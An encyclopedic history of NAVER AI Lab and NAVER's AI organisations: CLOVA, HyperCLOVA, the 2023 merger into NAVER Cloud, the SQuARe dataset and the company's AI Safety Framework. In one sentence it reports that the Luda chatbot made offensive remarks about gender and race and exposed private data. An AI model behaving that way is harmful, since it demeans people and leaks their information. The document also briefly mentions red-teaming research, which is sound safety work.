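# NAVER AI Lab's place in NAVER's corporate structure

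## NAVER's AI groups and the beginnings of NAVER AI Lab, 2017–2022

NAVER AI Lab is the long-term artificial intelligence research group of NAVER, the South Korean company that runs the country's leading search portal. Its researchers work on computer vision, language models, learning algorithms and human-computer interaction, and publish at academic conferences. NAVER announced the lab in October 2020 and has since reorganized its AI groups several times, which makes the lab's place in the company hard to state.

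NAVER describes the lab's place in the company differently on three recruitment pages. On one, NAVER calls it "the mid&long-term AI research team of NAVER". On another, NAVER labels it "NAVER AI LAB l CLOVA", after the company's AI brand, and gives it the task of supporting CLOVA's research leadership. On the third, which dates from after a 2023 merger, NAVER places both CLOVA and the lab inside a subsidiary, NAVER Cloud.

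### Who is who

NAVER headquarters means NAVER Corporation, the listed parent company, which dates from 1999 and lives mainly on search advertising and online shopping.

NAVER Cloud is a NAVER subsidiary that sells computing and software to other businesses. It was called NAVER Business Platform until October 19, 2020. In its half-year report to investors, *반기보고서* (2021), NAVER said it changed the name because it wanted a single, stronger channel for sales to businesses.

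CLOVA began in 2017 as the name of a voice assistant and the AI platform under it. The unit that built them was also called CLOVA, and it was part of the parent company, NAVER, rather than a subsidiary. But in a half-year report, NAVER already counted CLOVA's software revenue under "cloud", along with NAVER Cloud's.

NAVER LABS is easily confused with NAVER AI Lab but is a separate organization. It started in 2013 as an in-house research group and is now a subsidiary for robotics, self-driving and spatial technology (정, 2026, *자율주행, 로봇⋯사업 목적 재정비한 네이버랩스*). NAVER incorporated it in January 2017 and bought Xerox's European research center that June. The center, now NAVER LABS Europe, is in Grenoble, France, and describes its focus as AI for robotics.

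NAVER ran CLOVA as a company-in-company (CIC), a unit inside the parent with much of the freedom of an independent business. In *Company-in-Company (CIC)*, a page for job applicants, NAVER explains that it turns units with high growth potential into CICs and lets them make their own decisions so that they can move faster. CLOVA's head accordingly had the title of chief executive. At Kakao Enterprise, part of a rival Korean internet group, CICs decided on their own personnel and finances, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Enterprise Cold Wind... Establishment of Cloud and Search CIC*. NAVER's description is vaguer, so CLOVA may have had more or less control than Kakao Enterprise's CICs.

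NAVER dropped the CIC system in April 2024 after nine years, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Simplifies Job Titles to C-Level and Leaders*, which puts its start around 2015. Under the system, NAVER could move people in or out of a CIC by changing its own organization chart, whereas moving them to NAVER Cloud or NAVER LABS meant moving them to another company.

### From CLOVA AI Research to NAVER AI Lab

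The lab's origin is easiest to follow through the career of Ha Jung-woo, its first head. Ha took a doctorate in computer science at Seoul National University in 2015 and joined NAVER the same year. For a lecture he gave in 2021, Seoul National University published his posts month by month:

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| March 2015 – December 2016 | Tech lead, NAVER Labs |
| October 2016 – May 2017 | Project manager, CLOVA music |
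| January 2017 – February 2020 | Leader, CLOVA AI Research |
| March – September 2020 | Head, CLOVA AI Research |
| From October 2020 | Head, NAVER AI Lab |

The NAVER Labs that Ha joined was still the in-house group. It became a company in January 2017, the month he took over CLOVA AI Research, so his early post there does not make NAVER AI Lab an offshoot of the robotics subsidiary. (A later conference biography, SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, has him leading CLOVA AI Research "since 2015". CLOVA did not exist yet, and the university's list is the better guide.)

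NAVER announced the lab on October 7, 2020. According to Lee's *Naver Establishes AI Research Institute... Dedicated to Mid- to Long-Term Research*, it moved the advanced research group out of the CLOVA CIC, enlarged it and made it a separate institute. The company promised substantial hiring and more joint projects with universities. The lab was to share its results with CLOVA and NAVER LABS, and NAVER planned to use them in its search engine and other services. The lab was separate from CLOVA but evidently stayed a unit of the parent company, since the corporate history in NAVER's 2021 half-year report lists the incorporation of NAVER LABS but no such step for the AI lab. Lee names Ha as the person in charge and mentions no one above him.

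Less than a year later, Ha described the arrangement differently. *네이버 AI플랫폼 CLOVA 그리고 초대규모 AI HyperCLOVA* (하, 박 et al., September 2021), an overview of CLOVA with Ha (하) as first author, called NAVER AI Lab the organization responsible for CLOVA's mid- and long-term research. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier announcement, which had taken the lab out of CLOVA. Both accounts come from NAVER, so neither can easily be dismissed as an outsider's mistake.

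The likeliest reading is that the 2020 announcement described the organization chart and the 2021 article described the work. On the chart, the lab stood beside CLOVA. In practice it went on doing CLOVA's long-range research, with many of the same people. The examples in the 2021 article point the same way. 하 and colleagues list three achievements of the lab:

- StarGAN (2018), an image generator that converts pictures between many styles or attributes with one network, where earlier methods needed a separate one for each pair.
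- CutMix (2019), a way of mixing training images that makes image classifiers more accurate and harder to fool.
- AdamP (2021), a training algorithm that strips out the part of each update that does nothing to reduce the model's error.

Two of the three came out before the lab existed. Ha and his co-authors treated the lab as CLOVA AI Research under a new name.

### Mission and research fields

NAVER gives the lab three aims on its CLOVA-labeled recruitment page: long-term research of use to the AI community, support for "global AI R&D leadership of NAVER CLOVA", and sustainable growth for NAVER and for the small businesses and creators on its platform. Only the first is an aim that an academic laboratory would share, and NAVER did expect papers to turn into products. 하 and colleagues describe a loop that CLOVA had followed since early 2017, in which data is used for research, research is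 used in engineering, and the resulting services bring in users and more data. They say that over 40 percent of CLOVA's published research had been used in services, directly or indirectly. Their examples include a meeting transcriber and an automated caller that checked on people during the pandemic.

The lab's share of this output is hard to work out because NAVER did not usually count it separately. For 2021, NAVER (2021) credited 66 papers at leading conferences to its "AI division" and 112 to the company and its affiliates together.

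The research list for job applicants is long. It runs from image recognition and audio to medical records and the design of interfaces, and one of its headings is "Trustworthy AI". Under that heading NAVER lists five lines of work:

- Explanation: finding out why a model gave a particular answer, with causal inference as one of the tools.
- Robustness: keeping a model accurate when someone tampers with its input, or when the data differ from those it trained on.
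- Fairness: removing biases that a model has picked up from its data.
- Uncertainty: making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.
- Privacy: training on personal data without exposing individuals, for instance by leaving the data on users' own devices.

The list also includes two related problems under language models, which are how to control what a model writes and how to stop it making things up. A recruitment page is weak evidence of what a lab does, because a lab can list a topic without working on it, but NAVER did have some activity in this area. 하 and colleagues report that by September 2021 NAVER was doing joint research on trustworthy AI with the University of Tübingen in Germany and had published a set of AI ethics principles with a policy group at Seoul National University. These are mostly questions about whether a model is accurate, is fair and protects private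 information. The wider safety remit came later, with the Future AI Center that NAVER set up under its chief executive in January 2024.

### HyperCLOVA, a model from several teams

HyperCLOVA, NAVER's first very large language model, is the best test of how separate the lab was. The project began in September 2020, a month before the lab's launch. With GPT-3, OpenAI had just shown that one large model could do many language tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but GPT-3's training data contained almost no Korean. NAVER installed a supercomputer that October and unveiled HyperCLOVA on May 25, 2021, presenting it as a matter of "AI sovereignty" for Korea. Jeong Seok-geun, chief executive of the CLOVA CIC, gave the keynote.

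The technical paper came out that September: Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*. It has 37 authors, and their affiliations break down like this:

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| CLOVA only | 23 |
| CLOVA and NAVER Search | 6 |
| CLOVA and NAVER AI Lab | 4 |
| NAVER Search only | 2 |
| NAVER AI Lab only | 1 |
| Search Solutions, a NAVER subsidiary | 1 |

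So CLOVA built the model with substantial help from the search team, whose product was the first to use it. The lab had only five authors on the paper, but its role was not marginal, since they included Ha and one of the three joint first authors, Sang-Woo Lee. Four of the five also listed CLOVA as an affiliation, a year after the lab had supposedly left it. Author lists cannot show who did how much, but these affiliations suggest that the lab and CLOVA were not sharply separated.

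The paper lists no one from NAVER Cloud as an author, but Kim and colleagues thank the company for technical support with the training environment. The training ran on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors, and the largest model in the paper took 13.4 days to process 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). NAVER Cloud supplied the machines in 2021 and would house the whole operation two years later.

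At launch, NAVER said HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, more than GPT-3's 175 billion, and its careers page repeats the figure. The largest model in Kim and colleagues' paper has 82 billion. The figures differ because HyperCLOVA was a family of models, and the paper covered eight of the smaller ones, starting at 137 million parameters. Kim and colleagues chose this range because OpenAI had published little about models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which are cheaper to run in a real service. 하 and colleagues describe sizes up to 205 billion (presumably the same top model, rounded differently) and add that the 39 and 82 billion versions were already used in search and shopping.

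The 82-billion-parameter model performed well in Korean but poorly in translation from Korean to English. Given 70 examples in the prompt, it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with 89.7 percent for a smaller model fully trained on that task. In translation from Korean to English, it scored 10.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a specialized system scored 40.3. The researchers suspected that the cause was a shortage of English in the training data, which was 97 percent Korean.

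A more durable finding was that splitting Korean words from their attached particles and endings before training helped a good deal. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the score for sorting news headlines by topic rose from 48.3 to 58.7.

The paper also has a page on risks. Its first example of misuse is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, but it gives more space to Luda, a Korean startup's chatbot that had recently caused a scandal. Users had directed sexual abuse at Luda, and the chatbot had made offensive remarks about gender and race and exposed its maker to legal trouble over private data. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that large models could go wrong in the same ways. They masked phone numbers, bank accounts and other identifiers in their training data, and discussed filtering the model's inputs and outputs as a safeguard during use.

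### The university centers

In May 2021, the month HyperCLOVA launched, NAVER agreed to set up two joint research centers. Ha co-directed the SNU-NAVER Hyperscale AI Center with Byung-Gon Chun of Seoul National University, as reported in Digital Journal's *NAVER and Seoul National University jointly establish hyperscale AI research center* (2021). He co-directed the KAIST-NAVER Hypercreative AI Center with Jaegul Choo of KAIST. The SNU center worked on large language models, including their tendency to generate false information and reproduce bias. The KAIST center worked on generating images, video and other media.

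Reports of the funding differ by a factor of ten. Kang's *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Massive AI Joint Research* gives the Seoul center's funding as "hundreds of billions" of won in the headline but several tens of billions over three years in the text. Buaeri's *Naver and KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center* gives hundreds of billions for the KAIST center, but a year later Lee's *Naver Opens AI Research Center at Second Headquarters '1784'* put the same three-year investment at several tens of billions. The smaller figure, equal to tens of millions of US dollars, is almost certainly correct. Korean speakers count large sums in units of 100 million, and "several hundred" of those units is easy to mistranslate as hundreds of billions.

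NAVER contributed money, data and time on its supercomputer, and in return the lab mostly gained people. About a hundred researchers from NAVER and the university were to take part in each center, and NAVER's scientists could supervise graduate students as adjunct professors. By December 2021, more than 50 students had worked on projects under the Seoul agreement and ten of them had become NAVER interns, according to Kang in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Large-Scale AI Research*. Papers also followed quickly, including some that same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The KAIST partnership produced a method for generating longer videos, and ICLR, another top conference, accepted the paper for 2022.

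In April 2022 the KAIST center moved into 1,160 square meters of NAVER's new second headquarters, close to the product teams. Lee names three NAVER researchers who were teaching at KAIST by then and describes them all as CLOVA staff. One of them, "Minseok Jang", is apparently Minsuk Chang, the only one of the HyperCLOVA paper's 37 authors whose sole listed affiliation is NAVER AI Lab.

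## The merger into NAVER Cloud, 2023

By the fall of 2022, CLOVA was in its fifth year, had about 700 employees, and seemed more likely than any other NAVER company-in-company to become a separate company. NAVER decided to merge it into NAVER Cloud instead. Choi reported the decision in *Naver AI Team Integrated into Naver Cloud... Expecting B2B Business Synergy* on November 3, 2022, citing industry sources. NAVER was due to explain it to CLOVA's staff at a town hall meeting that day, and to the whole company online on November 7. An unnamed NAVER official said only that the company was reviewing "various options".

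According to Choi, NAVER was also considering moving the three teams that made Papago, a translation service; Whale, a web browser; and NAVER Works, a package of workplace messaging, email and calendars.

A spin-off would presumably have left CLOVA to find its own business customers, whereas NAVER Cloud already had a sales operation. NAVER Cloud's sales were 860 billion won in 2021 and on course for 1 trillion in 2022. Much of this probably came from its parent, NAVER, because NAVER Cloud runs the computers behind hundreds of NAVER services. Consolidated accounts leave out such internal payments, and NAVER's *Integrated Report 2023* (2024) gives the group's cloud revenue for 2022 as only 403 billion won. NAVER Cloud had plenty of room to grow outside the group, and the merger let it sell CLOVA's products there.

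### The transfer

NAVER Cloud's board met on December 30 and made Kim Yu-won sole chief executive, as Choi reported in *Naver Cloud to Lead Global Growth Under Sole CEO Kim Yuwon*. Kim had previously run NAVER's data organization. Park Won-ki, who had been co-chief executive, took over business development in the Asia-Pacific region, where NAVER Cloud wanted to become one of the three largest providers.

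On January 2, 2023, NAVER moved CLOVA, Papago, Whale and NAVER Works into its subsidiary NAVER Cloud. Choi reports in *Nakao Restructures Organization for New Year... Tightening Global Market Strategy* that the subsidiary's workforce grew from about 900 to about 2,000. If CLOVA still had 700 people, they made up nearly two-thirds of the newcomers.

NAVER gives later dates in its integrated report, May for CLOVA and Papago and June for Works Mobile, the subsidiary behind NAVER Works. Most likely the teams began answering to Kim in January and the formal transfers took longer. Works Mobile was a separate company, so NAVER Cloud had to absorb it through a legal merger.

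### The commercial case

Kim said the merger would make NAVER Cloud more competitive by combining HyperCLOVA and NAVER's other technology with its cloud platform. NAVER later told investors much the same, explaining that its AI and business-software teams had been scattered across several divisions and that it wanted to bring researchers and cloud salespeople together to turn the technology into standard products.

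There was also a technical argument for the merger. A very large model needs many processors to train and run, and NAVER Cloud had supplied the ones that trained HyperCLOVA. In a keynote published as NAVER's *A World Where AI Becomes Everyone’s Competitive Edge* (2023), Kim called the cost of such infrastructure one of the AI industry's biggest concerns. Kim also wanted to sell "sovereign" cloud services, which keep a country's data in local data centers under local rules. Governments that buy these services may well want an AI model on the same terms.

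NAVER did something similar in Japan that spring. It moved the CLOVA team at LINE, its messaging affiliate, into Works Mobile Japan, again to sell more to businesses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Integrates AI Assistant into Collaboration Tools to Strengthen Japan B2B Business*. (The Asia Business Daily is Asia Economy's English name.)

Cloud revenue rose 11 percent in 2023 to 447 billion won, and grew from 93 billion won in the first quarter to 126 billion in the last. It is unclear how much the merger contributed, since NAVER began selling its new language model to businesses only in October. Cloud still made up 4.6 percent of the group's revenue, compared with 37 percent for search and its advertising. NAVER had put most of its AI staff in one of its smallest businesses, though its largest ones still depended on their work.

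### Where the lab went

NAVER states on a recruitment page that it integrated both CLOVA and NAVER AI Lab with NAVER Cloud in 2023, and in a June press release NAVER (2023) called Yun Sang-doo the "NAVER Cloud AI Lab leader". So the lab followed CLOVA into the subsidiary, although the two had been separated in 2020. The lab does not appear in the press lists of units that moved, or in the list in NAVER's integrated report.

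The lab also changed heads around this time. On May 17, The Asia Business Daily (2023) still described Ha Jung-woo as head of the "Naver AI Research Center", apparently a translation of the lab's name. Yun was head of the lab by June 13. By December, Ha was executive director of NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center, responsible for long-term AI research and strategy toward the wider AI industry, according to his SEMICON Korea conference biography.

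NAVER did not say in its June release whom Yun reported to. It was probably Ha, who had run the lab until that spring and whose new center was responsible for long-term research, but this is an inference from their job descriptions.

The teams that built the HyperCLOVA models formed another part of NAVER Cloud, the Hyperscale AI organization. Sung Nakho, an executive vice president, headed it in August 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Sung Nakho, Executive Vice President of Naver Cloud*. It is less certain whether Sung already had that title in 2023.

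On paper, Ha's center was responsible for long-term work and the Hyperscale AI organization built the product. Both were under the same chief executive, Kim. If the 2020 organization chart was accurate, the lab and CLOVA had previously shared no boss below NAVER's own chief executive.

### HyperCLOVA X

Kim announced the new model, HyperCLOVA X, on February 27, 2023, and planned to release it in July, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'* (2023). NAVER launched the model on August 24 and opened a test version of CLOVA X, a chatbot, the same day. It also promised CUE:, a search service that generates its answers, for September.

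The parent company, NAVER, hosted the launch, and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, gave the keynote. NAVER Cloud had built the model, but NAVER wanted it for its own search, shopping and advertising businesses. NAVER Cloud began selling HyperCLOVA X to other companies on October 18, when it added the model to CLOVA Studio, its toolkit for building AI services, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver Cloud Launches Enterprise Solutions Based on HyperClovaX*. Customers could adjust the model there with a small amount of their own data. For customers unwilling to send data outside, NAVER Cloud offered Neurocloud, a version that runs on a closed network connected to the customer's own network.

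Kim announced in February that HyperCLOVA X had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean as ChatGPT, a much-repeated figure. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an account of NAVER Cloud's work published on a European Commission website, instead describes the training data as "6,500 times larger than that of GPT-3", with no mention of Korean. That can't be right, because there isn't that much text to train on. Kim's claim is plausible, and less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had used so little Korean.

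### Research after the move

In December 2023, NAVER (2023) published a count of its papers at leading AI conferences: 29 in 2019, 46 in 2020, 72 in 2021, 107 in 2022 and 93 in 2023. These figures are not evidence that moving researchers into a sales company caused the 13 percent drop in the last year.

These counts cover NAVER and NAVER Cloud together, so they include papers by CLOVA's engineers and others outside the lab. They also depend on what NAVER chose to count, and neither of the totals it had earlier published for 2021 matches the 72. Conferences take months to review a paper, so many of the papers published in 2023 must have been started before the merger.

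The same delay also weakens the case for NAVER's more positive interpretation. In June, NAVER reported 61 papers for the first half of the year and presented them as a sign of "technological synergy" in the newly merged organization. The papers it singled out include Rarity Score, which presents a way to measure how unusual an AI-generated image is. That paper had been online since June 2022, five months before anyone reported the merger plan.

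A better example of synergy is FlexRound, a method of compressing a trained model. It learns how best to round the model's numbers so that they take up less memory. NAVER planned to build it into HyperCLOVA X to cut running costs. A cloud company has an immediate use for this kind of research because it pays for the machines.

### SQuARe, a safety dataset tested on HyperCLOVA

The lab's safety research was less directly connected to the product. The best-documented example is *SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and answers. Most earlier work on harmful output had dealt with users who were trying to provoke it, while *SQuARe* focuses on people who ask sensitive questions but mean no harm. It defines three kinds of sensitive question: those about divisive issues, those where a clear ethical norm applies, and those that ask for a prediction.

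An answer had to be harmless and still address the question, so a generic refusal was not acceptable. For example, a model asked whether to invest in Samsung could reply that future share prices are hard to predict and that investors should be careful.

The researchers used HyperCLOVA itself to produce most of the text, and people to judge it:

1. They collected 18,566 Korean titles from popular news stories, petitions to the president's office and a daily list of social issues. For each title, they had HyperCLOVA generate some related keywords and then several sensitive questions, with ten sample questions in the prompt as a guide.
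2. A filter removed questions that were merely factual. Crowd workers, 258 in all, checked the remainder, with three people judging each question.
3. HyperCLOVA then generated both acceptable and unacceptable answers.
4. A classifier, a small model trained to tell the two apart, picked out the answers on which its own predictions had wavered most. The workers labeled these, so that their time went on the hard cases.

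Lee and colleagues went through this cycle three times, retraining the filter and the classifier on the new labels. They ended up with about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones.

To test the dataset, they trained a new classifier on it. They then had HyperCLOVA generate eight answers to each question instead of one, and used the classifier to pick the most acceptable. Human judges found that the share of unacceptable answers fell from 45.1 percent to 20.8 percent for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4 percent to 7.8 percent for GPT-3.

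The simple filter greatly improved HyperCLOVA's answers, but about one in five was still unacceptable, which made it roughly as good as GPT-3 without a filter. The method also leaves the underlying model unchanged, and generating eight answers takes more computing than generating one. The classifier was right only about 75 percent of the time, perhaps because people also disagree about what is acceptable. Agreement among the workers was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

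The test used the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA model from 2021, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, as the version of GPT-3 in the comparison had been by OpenAI. The result therefore can't be carried over to HyperCLOVA X, which NAVER launched three months after the paper appeared. In the Futurium account, NAVER Cloud credits safety datasets with making HyperCLOVA X safer, but the two it names are KoSBi and KoBBQ, both about social bias in Korean. Its only measurement there, a 16.47 percent fall in unsafe output after filtering with KoSBi, comes from research on the older HyperCLOVA.

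SQuARe is also evidence of how the lab worked after the merger. Three of its authors, including Ha, listed both NAVER AI Lab and NAVER Cloud as affiliations, much as the lab's authors on the HyperCLOVA paper had listed CLOVA. NAVER Cloud paid for the project but had largely inherited it, since the work grew out of a year of meetings between AI researchers, lawyers and social scientists at NAVER's AI Ethics Forum, and most of the authors came from universities.

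Two other safety papers came out of NAVER's university partnerships that year. ProPILE, from NAVER Cloud and the University of Tübingen, checks whether a language model leaks personal information, and its developers tried it on Meta's OPT-1.3B model, according to *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024). *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), from the joint center with Seoul National University, describes a way to use fewer attempts to find prompts that make a model produce harmful output. The method uses the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next.

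NAVER publicized this work at the end of the year. It had been one of two Korean companies at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, and in NAVER's December release Ha promised that the company would put more effort into AI safety research.

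## The Future AI Center and its safety remit, January 2024 to mid-2025

On January 1, 2024, a few weeks after Ha promised more work on AI safety, NAVER created the Future AI Center. The center reported directly to Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of the parent company, NAVER. Ha became its head and kept his post at NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, which relied on industry sources, gave the center the job of both advancing AI technology and making it safer. The newspaper listed these tasks:

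- research on technology that makes AI safer
- AI ethics policy
- development and risk management of HyperCLOVA X
- safety research with NAVER's joint research centers

The development of HyperCLOVA X is an odd item on this list, because the Hyperscale AI organization at NAVER Cloud built the model. NAVER may have meant only the safety side of development, such as testing and training data.

In a May 2024 interview with The Asia Business Daily (*Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*), Ha said that NAVER had seen HyperCLOVA as a "double-edged sword" even before its release. The company had set up a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Ha said the center grew out of the same concern, and that NAVER now wanted to govern AI safety across the whole company.

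The center's size is unclear. The Asia Business Daily mentions "a team of about 100 members", but in a clause about Ha, whom it has just introduced as head of the AI Innovation Center. The team members could have worked for the Future AI Center, the NAVER Cloud unit, or both.

In the same reorganization, NAVER put Yoo Bong-seok in charge of the Policy and RM (risk management) division, which handled legal affairs, government relations and personal information. Yoo was to oversee policy and risk for the whole company, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver implements first 2024 organizational changes* (2024). The same article calls the Future AI Center an "AI research and policy organization", so two executives had some responsibility for AI policy and AI risk from the first week.

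### When the lab moved

By October 2026, NAVER AI Lab was part of the Future AI Center at NAVER's headquarters (이, 2026, *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*). No source gives the date of the move. NAVER still placed the lab in NAVER Cloud in June 2023, and the center did not exist until January 2024, so the lab must have moved between then and October 2026.

The best argument for an early move is the figure of 100 people, which is much more plausible for a center that had just taken over a research lab than for a new policy office. The argument fails if the figure refers to Ha's staff at NAVER Cloud.

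There is more evidence for a later move, though none of it is strong:

- Ha kept the NAVER Cloud post, whose duties included long-term research. In April 2024 he appeared for NAVER Cloud, under that title, at the signing of a research agreement with the chipmaker Intel, in a photograph that NAVER published.
- In an August 2024 article, NAVER (2024) called the center "dedicated to AI safety research". That would be a strange description of a unit that contained the lab, most of whose research was on other subjects.
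- In the Korean text of its 2024 safety policy, NAVER (2024) called the center a working-level discussion body in which several departments took part, which does not sound like the home of a research lab either.

The January press reports do not mention the lab, but the omission is weak evidence, since press lists of the units that moved to NAVER Cloud in 2023 also left it out. Ha's SEMICON Korea biography gives both of his titles but describes his duties together, without saying which unit did what. The lab probably stayed in NAVER Cloud at first and moved to the center later. If it still reported to Ha at NAVER Cloud during 2024, the lab and the center were linked at least through him.

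### The AI Safety Framework

The AI Safety Framework (ASF), which NAVER published on June 17, 2024, shows the center's role most clearly. NAVER's founder, Lee Hae-jin, had promised it a month earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. The newspaper's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first of its kind in South Korea.

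NAVER (2024) divides the dangers of AI into "loss of control" and "misuse", with separate procedures for each. It also acknowledges the technical limitations of current AI but gives no procedure for addressing them.

The English text defines loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean text describes it more plainly as the danger that people will one day be unable to influence AI systems. Ordinary automation does not count. The Korean text adds that this risk does not rise steadily as systems improve, but some people think it could appear once systems are advanced enough, so NAVER planned to keep checking for it.

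How often it checks depends on which of three classes a system belongs to:

| Class | When NAVER assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI (very large models in general) | No set schedule |
| Frontier AI (the most capable systems that exist now or will soon) | Every three months, or sooner if capability has grown sixfold |
| Future AI | To be decided later |

Capability is hard to measure, so NAVER uses training compute as a proxy for it. If a new version of a frontier model took six times as much compute to train as the last one, NAVER would assess it immediately instead of waiting for the quarterly review. This rule is simple to apply, but it can miss a model that improves through better data or training methods.

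The larger gap is that NAVER's "AI risk assessment scale" sets a timetable for checking for loss of control but no method for doing so. The framework specifies no tests, no level of danger that would be too high, and no action for NAVER to take if an assessment went badly.

The procedure for misuse is more complete. Misuse covers the use of AI in dangerous fields, with biochemical weapons as the main example, and any other use that goes against a system's purpose. NAVER rates each system on two points. One is whether it has a general purpose or is meant for a special field where the work itself is sensitive. The other is how much it needs safeguards, which several departments judge together by identifying possible harms over the system's whole life and estimating how likely they are. The two ratings determine what happens:

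| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Hold back until further safeguards have reduced the risk |
| Special purpose | Release only to authorized users | Do not release |

Under these rules, a public chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would presumably be general-purpose with a high need for safeguards. NAVER would have to block that ability before releasing the chatbot. A tool built for biochemists could go to qualified users, provided it needed few other safeguards.

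On the same day, NAVER gave two different rules for the most dangerous combination, a special-purpose system that needs extensive safeguards. In its press release, NAVER said it would withhold any system that needed such safeguards until it had reduced the risk, whatever the system's purpose. Under the framework, NAVER does not release a special-purpose system of that kind at all. NAVER adds there that such cases may exist "in theory", so it apparently did not expect to meet one soon.

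NAVER does not define "low" and "high", so two careful teams could rate the same chatbot differently. It does name some of the safeguards it already used, including three datasets, *SQuARe*, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which it says it applied to HyperCLOVA X. *SQuARe* came partly from NAVER AI Lab, and its use here is the best-documented link between the lab's research and the company's safety policy. NAVER gives no figures for how much the datasets helped.

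### Who decides

Three bodies share the governance of AI risk under the 2024 framework:

1. The Future AI Center brings different teams together to discuss the possible risks of AI systems.
2. A risk management working group decides which of these issues to take to the board.
3. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Discussion therefore starts at the center, but the framework does not allow it to block a release, or to go to the board if the working group decides against raising an issue. NAVER does not say who rates a system, or who holds it back while the board considers the matter. In the Korean text, NAVER says it is still building the whole structure.

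The center's formal role was therefore smaller than the January press reports implied. It may have had more influence informally, because Ha could speak directly to Choi, but the framework does not mention the chief executive.

### Revisions to the framework

NAVER's current copy of the 2024 framework has the original date but lists the "NAVER AI Safety Center" as its manager. NAVER did not set up that center until March 2026, so it must have changed the cover afterwards. The rules match the English version that NAVER (2024) posted in August 2024.

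The real revision is ASF 2.0, dated July 7, 2026, in which NAVER (2026) calls the original a "Beta". It covers whole services such as search and shopping, while the original mainly covered models. NAVER's reason is that one service may now combine several models, and that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another.

NAVER dropped the scale for loss of control, along with the three-month reviews and the sixfold trigger. It says it built the new list of risks on the misuse half of the old framework. The list's nine categories pair each of three groups (users, the wider public and the "AI service ecosystem") with each of three harms (physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination). NAVER notes that AI agents increasingly reason and act for themselves within limits that users set. For now it promises only to examine any new risks they bring, which is a weaker commitment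 than a scheduled review.

NAVER also changed the misuse ratings. "Special" now refers to the uses classed as high-impact under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. If such a service could do serious harm, NAVER assesses its impact before launch and keeps testing it afterwards. No rating now leads directly to a decision not to release a service. NAVER could still hold back a service that failed its safety evaluation, but it no longer has a stated rule that it will.

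The new framework no longer mentions the Future AI Center. Service teams apply the framework, the AI Safety Center guides and supports them, and the board makes the final decision. The AI Safety Center belongs to the office of the Chief Responsibility Officer, a post that went to Yoo Bong-seok in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. Yoo, who had taken over company-wide risk management when the Future AI Center was created in 2024, thus became responsible for AI safety as well.

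정 (2026) writes in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* that NAVER published a progress report in September 2026 with examples of the new framework in use. According to the headline of Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026), the work involved 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks.

### Work outside NAVER

In 2024, Ha advised on a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The UN had set up the 39-member body in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Ha was not a member, but he joined video meetings as a technical expert. Other companies, including Kakao, also contributed.

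NAVER joined the AI safety working group of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, at the group's invitation. The working group was writing benchmarks, standard tests for comparing how safe different models are. Ha was interested in how universal such tests could be. He said in the May interview that age, region and feminism were especially sensitive subjects in South Korea, while race was in the United States, so a model might need different training for each country.

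NAVER also joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops technical standards for tracing digital content to its source. In a December 2024 press release, NAVER (2024) said it had joined in July and was the first Korean company to do so. But in its August article, NAVER was still "looking to join". The article may have been out of date when it appeared, since NAVER's English version of the safety framework came out seven weeks after the original announcement.

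NAVER credits the company, not the center, with the MLCommons and C2PA work and with the "red teaming challenge" of April 2024, in which members of the public tried to make language models produce harmful or false answers. According to the Korean version of NAVER's account, government agencies and other AI companies also took part in the challenge, though the English version makes it sound like NAVER's own event.

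The center played a small part in the UN event in Geneva on December 5, 2024. A Seoul National University policy group, the Universal Rights Group and South Korea's mission to the UN hosted the event, which covered how to apply human rights to new technology. Park Woo-chul, a lawyer from Policy and RM, spoke for NAVER. Ha appears in the press release only as the source of a closing quotation.

Park's subject was CHEC, a consultation process that NAVER began in 2022. Its advisers discuss how an AI service might affect society with the people planning and building it, from the first plans until after the launch. NAVER stresses that this is not an inspection and says its AI Policy team gives the advice. So although AI ethics policy was one of the center's listed tasks, another team ran the process that put it into practice.

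### The April 2024 restructuring

Three months after creating the center, NAVER reorganized most of the parent company. It replaced its five CICs with 12 specialized units, grouped under "Product & Platform", "Business & Service" and "Content". It also set up three committees under Choi, for global management, product and technology, and employee growth. Some smaller services, including the video-streaming service CHZZK, became "cells" that could later grow into CICs.

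Nothing suggests that this changed the lab or the center. Neither NAVER's announcement nor Asia Economy mentions them. If the lab was still in NAVER Cloud, a separate company, the change did not apply to it. The center was already outside the CICs.

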